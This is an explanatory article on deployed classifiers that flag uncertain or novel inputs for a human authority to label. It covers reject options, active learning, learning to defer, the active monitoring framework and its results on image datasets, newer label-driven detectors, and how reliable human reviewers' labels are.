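# Asking a person to label flagged inputs during deployment: the authority, the confidence signal and the cost of queries

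## What it means for a deployed system to ask a person for labels

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal in them, chest X-rays by diagnosis, or forum posts by whether they break the rules. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, whether or not that answer is right. Some organisations therefore add a second step. Software flags predictions that look unreliable, a person supplies the correct labels for those inputs, and the system acts on the person's labels instead of the model's. Developers can later retrain the model on these labels. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a similar arrangement for content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out content that is easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators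 screen the rest.

Several research fields study this arrangement, using different terms. Most of the useful terms come from runtime monitoring, the study of software that checks another program while it runs. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that starts work in a new home with a classifier that covers a fixed list of objects. Some objects in the home belong to a *novel class*, a kind of input absent from the training data, so none of the model's possible answers is correct. A *monitor* is a component that watches the model's inputs, inner values or outputs and raises a *flag*, a warning that a particular prediction may be wrong. The *authority* is the person, panel or other trusted source that then gives the correct label (other papers use "oracle", "expert" or "mentor"). A *query* is a request to the authority for one label,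 and *deferral* means handing the decision to the authority instead of acting on the model's answer. The two usually happen together, though a developer may also query an input after the system has acted on it, only to get a label for training.

Monitors rely on a *confidence signal*, which is any information about how likely the model, or its monitor, is to be right. One example is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class. For language models, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, have the model answer the same question several times and use the number of matching answers as the signal. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. High agreement between a model's answers does not guarantee calibration, or even a correct answer.

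### Three ideas of what a query is for

The oldest idea is that a system asks a person for a label to avoid a mistake. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that can decline to answer, known as a *reject option*, to as early as 1957. Chow then worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. No rule does better if the probabilities are correct, so the method depends on calibration. In a typical use, reading hand-printed forms, a human transcriber types in the characters that the machine rejects, so fewer wrong characters reach the database but the transcriber has more work.

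The theory assigns a fixed penalty to every rejected input and leaves out what the transcriber does next, or whether there is one. It does distinguish reasons for rejecting an input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates *ambiguity rejection*, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to draw the boundary between them, from *novelty rejection*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

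In active learning, the purpose of a query is to teach the model. Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989), in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, proposed a method for problems in which unlabelled data are easy to get and labels are hard to get, and Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, developed it in full. One of their examples was speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling them is slow. At each step the algorithm computes a *region of uncertainty*, the part of the input space where two rules that fit every label so far would still give different answers. It queries the oracle only about inputs from that region, because the existing labels already determine the answers outside it.

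Cohn and colleagues' simplest illustration is a line of length one with a boundary somewhere along it. Each query at the midpoint of the uncertain stretch halves it, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth. With randomly drawn examples, the number needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε times log(1/ε), so an error of a thousandth requires thousands of examples. Gains on a realistic problem were smaller. They trained networks to decide whether an electrical power system was in a secure state, and with 2,500 examples the error was 4.21% after one round of selective sampling, compared with 4.82% with random sampling. The oracle in that experiment was a slow system of equations, not a person, and the theory assumes an oracle that makes no mistakes.

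Nobody in this setting is waiting for the answer, so a label that arrives next week is as good for training as one that arrives now. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of this literature measures the error rate of the finished classifier and ignores the mistakes made while it is learning.

Learning to defer takes into account who will decide the cases a model rejects. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) criticized the reject option for depending only on the model's confidence and ignoring the strengths and weaknesses of the person who decides those cases. If a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a form of skin cancer, but the doctor is even worse at it, it is better to act on the model's answer. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the system should defer more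 readily than the model's confidence alone would suggest. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, the system should probably defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the authority's loss is the same on every input, as an infallible oracle's would be.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the ideal rule for deferring to the authority when a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it and asking carries no penalty. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the most likely class for input *x* is correct, given the information available to the model, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the authority is correct on *x*. The system should defer exactly when *p*(*x*) ≤ *q*(*x*). More training data will not always close the gap between the two, because the authority may have information that the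 model lacks, such as records that privacy rules exclude from the training set.

A system can gain more from asking a person when the model and the person make their mistakes on different inputs. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured this on photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images and a group of AI models on 97.2%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the volunteer or the models had it would have given 99.4%. No real deferral rule gets that far, since that would require knowing in advance who was correct. The volunteers' figure comes from labelling the photographs on their own, and Bondi and colleagues found that people's accuracy on deferred images changes with what they learn about the machine's part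 in the task.

### One query, several purposes

In a working system, the same query usually serves all of these ends. Réveillard and colleagues begin with a customer-support service that has no stored answers at first. The service can send each question to a human expert, whose answer goes to the customer and into the system's records, or it can guess and get no feedback. Every call to the expert and every wrong guess carries a penalty. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much worse a learning system does in total than a stated ideal policy, here one that knows every correct label without asking. Saketos and colleagues add a waiting line, so one deferral settles a prediction, provides information about the model's reliability, and lengthens the wait for later questions.

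These purposes do not always favour the same inputs. If a smudged character could be a 3 or an 8, a transcriber who can see the rest of the form may well prevent a mistake, but the label does little to improve the model because the next smudge will be just as ambiguous. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a similar contrast over outliers, such as readings from a broken sensor, which a reject option should catch but which are not useful for active learning. But the first examples of a novel class can also look like outliers, and the model cannot learn the class without labels for them.

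In the melanoma case, the model's low confidence makes the input a candidate for both rejection and active learning, but the doctor is a worse judge than the model. Asking the doctor would replace a doubtful answer with a worse one and add the worse answer to the training data.

If few confident predictions are wrong, querying them averts few errors. But in many systems true labels arrive only for the inputs sent to the authority, which is called *selective feedback*, and without some labels for confident predictions nobody can tell whether the confidence is justified. Cohn and colleagues demonstrated this risk with a network learning a shape made of two separate triangles. They queried only points where the network's output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. The first random sample happened to contain no point from one triangle. The network's output there was a confident no, and after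 ten rounds of queries the method had still ignored that triangle. Saketos and colleagues guard against a related failure by having their algorithm assume that each confidence level is unreliable until it has enough labels. This leads to some early queries that would be unnecessary if more were known about the reliability of each level.

Methods also differ in which inputs they train the model to handle. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on inputs where the authority is weak. Retraining on the authority's labels for flagged inputs instead improves the model on cases that the authority used to handle. An operator who expects to keep the authority permanently has reason to prefer joint training, while one who wants to send it fewer queries each month will prefer retraining.

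### An example: 10,000 inputs a day

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 inputs a day and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. The monitor flags 600 inputs, of which 300 are errors, so *monitor precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are errors, is 50%. The other 200 errors go unflagged. The authority, one person, labels every flagged input and gets 90% of them right.

| | Inputs | Errors, model alone | Errors after the authority labels the flagged inputs |
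|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 260 |
| Accuracy | | 95.0% | 97.4% |

At 30 seconds per label, the work takes five hours. It removes 240 errors, so each error removed takes 75 seconds of the authority's time.

The authority never saw most of the remaining errors. Even a perfect authority would raise accuracy only to 98%, because the 200 unflagged errors would remain. To exceed 98%, the operator needs a better monitor or more flags, and more flags take more hours to label. Some of the authority's 60 wrong labels are also errors that the queries introduced. If the authority errs equally often on the half of the flagged inputs that the model got right and the half it got wrong, 30 of the wrong labels replace correct predictions.

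The improvement depends mostly on which inputs the operator sends to the authority. Suppose the authority were right on 90% of all inputs, not just the flagged ones, and the operator sent 600 inputs picked at random. The model would have got about 30 of those wrong and the authority would get 60 wrong, so the day's errors would rise from 500 to 530. Labelling all 10,000 inputs by hand would produce 1,000 errors and take 83 hours. An authority who is less accurate than the model overall still improves the system by labelling the flagged inputs, because the model is right on only half of them.

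Almost every figure in the example depends on a decision by the operator. The 90% depends on whom the system asks and what that person sees. Lukina and colleagues assume an authority that always gives the correct label, but they concede that such an authority may not exist in applications like medical imaging. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. An authority who sees the model's answers to these 600 inputs, half of which are wrong, may accept some of the wrong ones.

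Labeling all 600 flagged inputs takes five hours a day, which is worthwhile only if an error is serious enough. The operator may also have less time than that. A *query budget* is the largest number or share of inputs that the system may send to the authority. With four hours a day, the budget would be 480 queries, and the system would have to act without help or wait on the other 120 flagged inputs.

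The system also needs a rule for what to do with the answer. The simplest system accepts every label as final and stores it for retraining, including the 60 a day that are wrong, all of them for unusual inputs that the monitor flagged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) argues that requesting an answer and adopting it unchanged are separate choices. It gives the example of a weather model that tracks day-to-day changes in temperature but always forecasts too high by a steady amount. Its forecasts may not be worth requesting until the system has learned to subtract that error.

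## The active monitoring loop, from flag to retraining

Lukina and colleagues built a framework called *active monitoring*, which accepts every label from the authority as final. It runs alongside an image classifier whose inputs include novel classes. As labels arrive, the framework adjusts the monitor to raise fewer false alarms and retrains a copy of the classifier to cover the new classes. In 2023 the group published an extended version, with Konstantin Kueffner as first author, that adds a way of training the classifier to make novel inputs easier to detect.

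### From hidden-layer values to a flag

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and every neuron in a layer outputs a number. In layers near the output, images of the same class tend to produce similar numbers. The monitor stores the typical numbers for each class at one of these layers and compares them with the numbers each new input produces.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used boxes for this. They ran the network on its training images, collected the layer's values for every correctly classified image of a class, and sorted these into clusters, since one class often occupies several separate regions. For each cluster they stored each neuron's lowest and highest values, which define a box around the cluster. When a new input arrives, the monitor checks the boxes of the class that the network predicts. It accepts the prediction if the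 input's values fall inside one of them and raises a flag otherwise.

Such a monitor misses a novel input whose values fall inside a box of the predicted class. It also raises false alarms about familiar classes when the training images did not cover their full range. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms for inputs just outside a box, which a slightly larger box would have accepted, from those for inputs far outside, which suggest there was too little training data. But the monitor only accepts or rejects, so it gives the same warning in both cases.

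Lukina and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance. They first apply principal component analysis, a standard method that condenses the neurons' values into fewer numbers, and then look for clusters as before. Let *c* be the centre of a cluster, *r* the radius of the box around it in each dimension, and *p* the values of the new input. The distance from the input to the cluster is

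*d* = max over *i* of |*c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| / *r*ᵢ

The monitor measures how far the input is from the cluster's centre in each dimension, divides by the radius of the box in that dimension, and takes the largest result as the distance. Take a cluster with centre (2, 5) and radii (1, 2), and an input at (3.2, 6). In the first dimension the input is 1.2 from the centre, and 1.2 divided by 1 is 1.2. In the second it is 1 from the centre, and 1 divided by 2 is 0.5, so the distance is 1.2. Each class has its own threshold, initially 1, and the monitor flags this input because its distance exceeds that threshold. If the class has several clusters, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. A second cluster with the same radii and its centre at (4, 6) would give a distance of 0.8, and the input would pass.

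Because distances are divided by the radius, a distance of 1 corresponds roughly to the wall of the box. The distance monitor therefore initially flags nearly the same inputs as the box monitor, and most of any advantage must come from later threshold changes.

Because the formula keeps only the largest result, one unusual number is enough to raise a flag. An input that is typical in 39 dimensions but 1.1 radii from the centre in the fortieth is flagged, while an input 0.9 radii from the centre in every dimension is not. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current successor to the box monitor that counts how many values fall outside the box, over several layers instead of one, so the operator can set a threshold that tolerates a few odd values. The method does not query anyone for labels.

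### What the framework does with each label

For each flagged input, the framework sends the authority the image, the network's prediction and the distance, which Lukina and colleagues intend as a measure of the monitor's confidence. The authority returns a label, and the framework adds the labelled image to its training data. The next step depends on whether the label matches the prediction.

If it matches, the flag was a false alarm. The framework keeps track of the monitor's precision on the inputs labelled so far, and adapts the monitor only if precision is below a target of 0.9. It then shifts the cluster centres to take account of the new data and raises the threshold of the class concerned. If *d*\* is the old threshold and *d* the distance of the falsely flagged input,

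new threshold = *d*\* + (*d* − *d*\*) × *s*\*/*s*

Here *s* is the number of labelled examples of the class in the training data, and *s*\* is the number the framework requires before it trains the network on a new class. In most of the experiments, *s*\* is 5% of the average number of training images per class. A class that was on the list from the beginning has roughly that average number, so *s*\*/*s* is about 0.05. If its threshold is 1 and a false alarm has a distance of 1.6, the new threshold is 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.03.

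The threshold would have to reach 1.6 for this input to pass, so the update closes only a twentieth of the gap. Small steps keep a single outlier from distorting the monitor, but an identical image the next day would probably raise another false alarm. The steps are much larger for a class that the network has only just learned, because *s* is barely above *s*\* and one false alarm can close almost the whole gap.

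This update can only raise a threshold, because a false alarm always lies beyond the old one. A novel input that passed without a flag would be a reason to lower the threshold, but with selective feedback the framework never obtains labels for inputs that pass.

If the label differs from the prediction, the monitor was right to raise a flag, and the framework checks whether to retrain the network. Two conditions trigger retraining:

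- The framework has collected *s*\* labels for a new class. For handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images per class, that means about 300 labels.
- The network's measured performance has dropped below 95% of its original level. The framework measures this only on inputs that the monitor flagged and the authority labelled, which are not a fair sample of the stream.

Retraining uses *transfer learning*, which reuses most of a trained network. The framework replaces the output layer with one that has an output for every class, old and new, and trains the resulting network on the stored images. These include a sample of the original training data, since a network trained only on new classes tends to lose accuracy on the old ones. The framework then gives the monitor clusters for the new classes, with thresholds of 1.

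Lukina and colleagues intend the retrained copy to support the monitoring, not to replace the original network. An operator who wanted to act on the copy's predictions would first have to check whether they are good enough, and on some datasets they were not.

On a laptop processor, retraining the network took between 19 seconds and six minutes, depending on the dataset. Rebuilding the monitor usually took less than six minutes, but it took 41 minutes for one set of colour photographs, which needed a slower form of principal component analysis. Inputs keep arriving in the meantime, so a time-critical system would have to put off these updates until a quiet period.

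### Results on five image datasets

Lukina and colleagues tested the framework on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST). For each dataset, they trained a network on about half the classes, then ran it on a stream containing all of them. The query limit was 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST. They ran every test five times on reshuffled data.

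They compared the distance monitor with a monitor that flags inputs at random, the box monitor, and one based on *softmax*, the function that converts a classifier's final outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax monitor flags an input when the largest of these numbers is below 0.9. Henzinger and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach, which is that ordinary training does not make a network less confident on novel inputs. All four monitors used the same rules for retraining the network, but only the distance monitor adjusted itself after false alarms.

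The table gives the average monitor precision, followed by the highest number of classes that the network learned.

| Dataset | Classes (known at first) | Query limit | Distance | Box | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 (5) | 3,000 | 0.81; 10 | 0.60; 10 | 0.71; 10 | 0.48; 6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 10 (5) | 3,000 | 0.74; 9 | 0.54; 9 | 0.70; 10 | 0.50; 8 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 (5) | 2,500 | 0.75; 10 | 0.61; 10 | 0.53; 10 | 0.41; 10 |
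| GTSRB | 43 (22) | 1,960 | 0.67; 37 | 0.70; 38 | 0.75; 34 | 0.29; 25 |
| EMNIST | 47 (24) | 11,280 | 0.81; 42 | 0.71; 47 | 0.69; 47 | 0.39; 47 |

The distance monitor had the highest precision on four of the five datasets. Its lead over the box monitor is the most informative result, because the two start out nearly the same. A separate test on MNIST suggests that the moving thresholds are responsible, since precision was lower when they stayed fixed.

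On traffic signs, softmax came first with 0.75, and the distance monitor came third with 0.67. Lukina and colleagues explain in the extended version that traffic signs share many features. This makes them easy to learn, but once the network has learned most of them, a new sign can lie very close to the known ones.

Higher precision did not lead to more learning. The distance monitor never learned more classes than its best rival, and on three datasets it learned fewer. On EMNIST, even random flagging learned all 47 classes, five more than the distance monitor. The number of queries and the retraining threshold explain much of random flagging's results. On MNIST, 3,000 random queries over ten classes give about 300 labels per class. Retraining needs about that many, so most of the new classes probably fell slightly short. On EMNIST, random queries give about 240 labels per class, and retraining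 needs only 120.

Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that flagged everything would learn new classes fastest, but they prefer one whose warnings are usually genuine. That choice is reasonable when the authority's time is scarce, but less obviously right in the first weeks of a deployment, when unknown classes are the main source of errors.

The distance monitor sent many queries at first and steadily fewer as the network learned, and it ended up with the fewest on every dataset except traffic signs. The softmax monitor's queries sometimes increased over time, probably because networks are less confident about classes they have learned from few examples.

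The distance monitor's queries may have fallen partly because its thresholds rose, which reduces queries whether or not the network has learned anything. The target precision was 0.9, and the monitor never averaged more than 0.81, so it probably spent most of each run below its target. If so, most false alarms would have raised a threshold. Higher thresholds could also explain why the monitor missed five classes on EMNIST.

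The retrained networks varied widely in accuracy:

| Dataset | Retrained by the framework | Trained on all classes from the start |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The original network is a useful baseline because it gets every image from the missing classes wrong. On CIFAR10 it correctly classified 83% of images from its own five classes, or about 42% of images from all ten. The framework raised this to 54%. For this dataset, Lukina and colleagues lowered the trigger for learning a new class to 1% of the average class size, or about 50 labels, whereas full training used 5,000 images per class. On MNIST, by the same kind of estimate, accuracy rose from about 50% to 97%.

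### How the test conditions differ from deployment

Lukina and colleagues assume in their experiments that the authority is always right and answers at once. Neither version of the study reports human participants, and the labels that come with the datasets can serve as a perfect authority's answers. In the extended version, they note that the framework could send queries in batches to people who need longer to answer, which would only delay the retraining. But the flagged input also needs a decision, and they do not say what the system should do with it in the meantime.

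They also never tested whether the distance helps the person who receives it. An authority that is always right doesn't need a confidence measure. A real labeller might find one useful, but would first need to know what a distance of 1.2 means.

The biggest difference is probably how often novel inputs appear. With half the classes missing, about half the stream was novel at first, so even random flags were right about half the time. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of novel inputs and 20% of familiar ones, and the network classifies all the familiar ones correctly. If 500 of 1,000 inputs are novel, it flags 400 novel and 100 familiar ones, for a precision of 80%, close to the result on MNIST. If only 10 are novel, it flags 8 novel and 198 familiar ones, and precision falls below 4%.

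At that rate, collecting 300 examples of one new class would take about 37,500 inputs and 7,700 labels, even if all the novel inputs belonged to that class. The false alarms would also cause the framework to raise its thresholds repeatedly, which would save labels but let more novel inputs through. Lukina and colleagues list rare novel inputs as future work.

### Training the network to suit the monitor

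The distance monitor works best when each class forms tight clusters, but ordinary training does not require this. If the values for a class are spread out, its boxes are large, and a novel input can easily fall inside one. A lower threshold would catch more novel inputs, but it would also flag more unusual images from known classes. In the extended version, Lukina and colleagues address this by retraining the network so that the values for each class lie closer together.

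Training a network means reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network is from what its designers want. The usual classification loss, *L*ₙ, penalises wrong answers. To this they add a distance loss, *L*_d, which is simply the monitor's distance between a training image and the nearest cluster of its own class. Minimising the distance loss alone would ruin the classifier, because the network could pack the images of all classes into one place. They therefore minimise a weighted sum:

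*L* = *αβL*_d + (1 − *α*)*L*ₙ

The factor *β* scales the distance loss to the same size as the classification loss. The weight *α* depends on the network's current accuracy and a user-set minimum (90% in the experiments). At or below the minimum, *α* is 0 and only the classification loss counts. Above it, *α* = 1 − 10^(−*γ*), where *γ* rises linearly from 0 at the minimum to 1 at perfect accuracy, so *α* is about 0.68 at 95% accuracy and 0.9 at 100%. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 95%, which shifted the weight towards classification, and accuracy had recovered after three passes through the training data.

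The clusters move whenever the network changes, so the procedure recomputes them after every pass for the first half of the retraining. It then freezes the monitor so that the network has a fixed target.

Lukina and colleagues tried this on three of the five datasets. On traffic signs, the framework learned up to 42 of the 43 classes, compared with 37 before, but its precision stayed at 0.67, still lower than softmax's. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, precision rose by only 0.01 and the number of classes learned did not change.

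They also ran tests without queries, varying how many classes the network was trained on and how many new ones appeared. The monitor became more accurate in almost every case, while the network's own accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the gain came from catching more novel inputs, especially when there were several novel classes. False alarms also fell on MNIST but sometimes rose on the other two datasets, as one would expect if tighter clusters exclude more of the unusual images from familiar classes. An operator can do all of this before deployment, since it needs only the original training data.

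### Newer monitors that learn from labels

Retraining a network is slow and, as the CIFAR10 result shows, does not always work well with few labels. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, avoid it altogether. They start from a large vision model that already produces useful features for a wide range of images, and never change it. Each class is just an average of the features of its images. The monitor flags an input that is too far from every class average, and the authority's label then updates the average for that class:

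new average = (*n* × old average + features of the new image) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of earlier examples. The update takes less than 15 milliseconds and leaves the averages of the other classes as they were. The monitor continues to flag images that resemble a new class until the class has 30 labels.

With at most 50 examples of each new class, this system reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 54% for the 2021 framework. Much of the difference probably comes from the vision model. Accuracy was 81.9% when Kaymak and colleagues used a smaller model whose training data excluded classes similar to those in the test. Detection remained unreliable despite the better features. The reported scores imply that about a quarter of the flags on CIFAR-10 were false alarms and that the system missed about a quarter of the images it should have flagged. The labels again came from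 the dataset, and the paper states that "no human user is involved".

Other work deals with thresholds that can only rise. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), a person labels every flagged input and a small random share of those that pass, so the system can estimate how many novel inputs the monitor misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) builds on this method. In its main experiments the random share is 20%, so each novel input found among those that passed counts five times, once for itself and four times for others that nobody checked. The system sets the threshold so that the estimated share of missed novel inputs, plus a margin for statistical error, stays below 5%. Until it has enough labels to do so, it flags everything.

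ASAT also uses the labels to retrain the score itself. In some tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the share of familiar images that passed was over 40% higher than when only the threshold was adjusted. Yamada and colleagues prove that missed novel inputs stay below the limit with high probability, but the proof applies to a more cautious version of the algorithm than the one they tested, and it assumes that the kind of novel input does not change. When one test switched halfway through to novel images that were harder to tell apart from the familiar ones, misses exceeded 5% for a while.

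The guarantee requires many labels. In these experiments a fifth of the inputs were novel. If the monitor passes 5% of the novel inputs and 90% of the familiar ones, it flags 270 of every 1,000 inputs for labeling and passes 730. Checking a fifth of the 730 adds 146 labels, for a total of 416. The 5% limit that Lukina and colleagues used on most datasets would allow only 50 labels.

Random checks are unnecessary if every case eventually produces a label. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots that carry out written instructions, where each run ends in success or failure. After every run, the system refits the last layer of the monitor. If the run succeeded, the system also raises the alarm threshold by 0.045 if there was a false alarm, or lowers it by 0.005 if there was no alarm, so the threshold settles where about one success in ten sets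 off an alarm. In simulation, this usually kept the false alarm rate near that 10% target, although it reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, each labeled by a person as a success or failure. After a change of task, the updated monitor had a 66% chance of scoring a failed run higher than a successful one, compared with 54% for the same monitor without updates (50% is chance). Before the change, the updated monitor did worse, at 56% against 62%. A system that keeps learning from a few dozen outcomes can therefore lose some accuracy when conditions haven't changed.

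Two further systems suggest that the choice of inputs for the authority to label may matter less than expected. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for diseases that a medical classifier was not trained on. It requests labels for images that only just pass as familiar, since accepting an unknown disease as a known one is the most dangerous mistake. It stores the labels and adjusts the score of any new image that resembles a labelled one, without retraining. With labels for 5% of the images, the share of novel images that passed as familiar fell from 72.6% to 60.3%, at a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images through. When the system chose images at random and used the labels in the same way, the share was 62.5%. The experiments used benchmark annotations in place of physicians' answers.

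Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, found no significant difference between random and uncertainty-based selection in factory inspection. Their detector stores features of small image patches from normal products and flags anything too far from all of them. When an inspector marks a flag as a false alarm, the system adds the unfamiliar patches from that image to its store. Starting from ten images of good products, these corrections significantly improved detection in 12 of 15 product categories. Nearly all of the gain came from correcting false alarms, while removing stored patches after a missed defect had almost no effect.

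They measured these gains on images that were not used for corrections. Testing on the corrected images would have raised the score towards perfect, because the detector already stores their patches. But the inspector was simulated and always gave the right answer. Abbas and colleagues expect wrong labels to do the most harm when the store is small, which is also when the detector gains most from corrections.

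## What the authority does and how far its labels can be trusted

The simulated inspector in Abbas and colleagues' experiment only had to say whether a flag was a false alarm. Other systems ask the authority for more, and what a system can learn depends on what it asks for. Suppose an online shop's customer-service system flags a message that it may have misread. A person could respond in any of five roles:

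| Role | What the person does | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the label | Marks the message as a damage complaint | The correct class for this message |
| Approving or rejecting | Rejects the model's answer, "late delivery" | After an approval, the correct class; after a rejection, only that one class is wrong |
| Supplying information | Reports that the parcel arrived broken | A fact missing from the input, but not what follows from it |
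| Making the decision | Grants a refund | What this person chose in this case |
| Demonstrating the action | Writes the reply | One good reply, but not which others would have been acceptable |

Approving or rejecting is quick, but a rejection gives the model little to learn from when there are many classes. If a model reads 43 kinds of traffic sign, a rejection still leaves 42 possibilities. In the earlier example with 600 flagged inputs a day, a person who only approved or rejected answers would supply about 300 labels, all for inputs that the model had already got right. With two classes, rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so marking false alarms was enough for the factory detector.

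A decision is harder to learn from than a label because it depends on more than the facts. A manager may refund a customer who makes a doubtful damage claim because the item was cheap, and a model that treats every refund as proof of damage will draw the wrong conclusion. Demonstrations suit tasks such as steering a robot arm, which have no short list of answers to choose from. Some theoretical work calls an authority in this role a mentor.

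A single system can give the authority more than one role. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) works with classifiers that first predict concepts, which are intermediate features such as the wing colour of a photographed bird, and then derive the class from them. The system can defer to an expert on a concept or on the final class, and how often it defers depends on the expert's competence. The tests included experts who were perfect at one of these tasks and fallible at the other.

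### How often people are right about flagged inputs

Lukina, Kaymak and Abbas and their colleagues all tested their systems with an authority that never makes a mistake. An operator with real reviewers needs to know their accuracy on flagged inputs, because a test on ordinary inputs can be misleading. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example is right on 90% of a random sample but only 75% of the flagged inputs. This is possible because only 6% of inputs are flagged, too few to change the overall accuracy much. The reviewer would then get 150 of the 600 flagged inputs wrong instead of 60, and the day's errors would rise from 260 to 350. At 50% accuracy, asking the reviewer would not reduce errors, since the model is already right on half of the flagged inputs.

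*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do on inputs that a model defers. Its 226 online participants each classified 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When the two classes were equally common, participants were right 75% of the time. This isn't comparable with the classifier's 82% accuracy on all images, because the classifier would presumably do worse on the images it defers. The participants had an easier task than real reviewers would, because the researchers had removed poor photographs and any on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers agreed.

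Two other groups of participants saw sets in which 90% of the images belonged to one class, and their average accuracy was only 65% and 66%. Each group did worse on the class it saw more often. Participants correctly labelled 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a more even mix, so after a long run of identical answers they start to switch when they shouldn't, but they don't consider the evidence conclusive.

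Real deferral rules can produce sets as lopsided as these. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy rare in the training data, about 90% of the deferred images came from that class under two of the three methods they tried. So a reviewer's accuracy depends partly on what else the system sends. Mozannar and Sontag's rule doesn't account for this, because it treats the authority's chance of being right as fixed for each input.

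Inputs that confuse a model don't always confuse people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with the disagreement among many human labellers, using everyday pictures and photographs of facial expressions. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some flagged images are therefore easy for people, and some images that people disagree about are never flagged. The only way to find out how accurate reviewers are on flagged inputs is to have someone with better information check a sample of their labels.

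### Inputs with no agreed answer

Sometimes no further information would settle the label. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, but people who have read the same forum post carefully can disagree about whether it is offensive. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, people gave more than one valid label to 50.4% of the everyday pictures and 33.5% of the faces, while the models converged on one label.

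Language tasks can divide people even more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of sentences, chosen to have equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement. For each pair, 100 people had labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At least 80 of the 100 chose the same label for only 179 pairs.

On such inputs, the stored label depends on which reviewers were working. If 60% of all qualified reviewers would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, the majority of three reviewers picked at random will answer no 35% of the time. Whichever answer the majority gives then enters the training data as if it were a fact.

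An operator can write a rule that settles such cases, or store the share of people who gave each answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) takes the second approach and treats the shares as the quantity to estimate. If people split 60/30/10 over three labels, a single "correct" label doesn't show that more people chose the second than the third. But estimating the shares accurately takes many people. With ten, an estimate of a 60% share is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and with 100, by about five.

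### What a majority vote adds

Where a correct answer does exist, an operator can reduce mistakes by asking several people. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A majority vote of three reviewers raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and five reviewers would raise it to 94.2%. On a yes-or-no question, the operator can save labels without changing the result by asking the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. They disagree on 32% of inputs, so each input needs an average of 2.32 labels instead of three.

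Voting helps less when the inputs are hard. Three reviewers who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority only 64.8% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time on a yes-or-no question, voting lowers accuracy to 42.5%.

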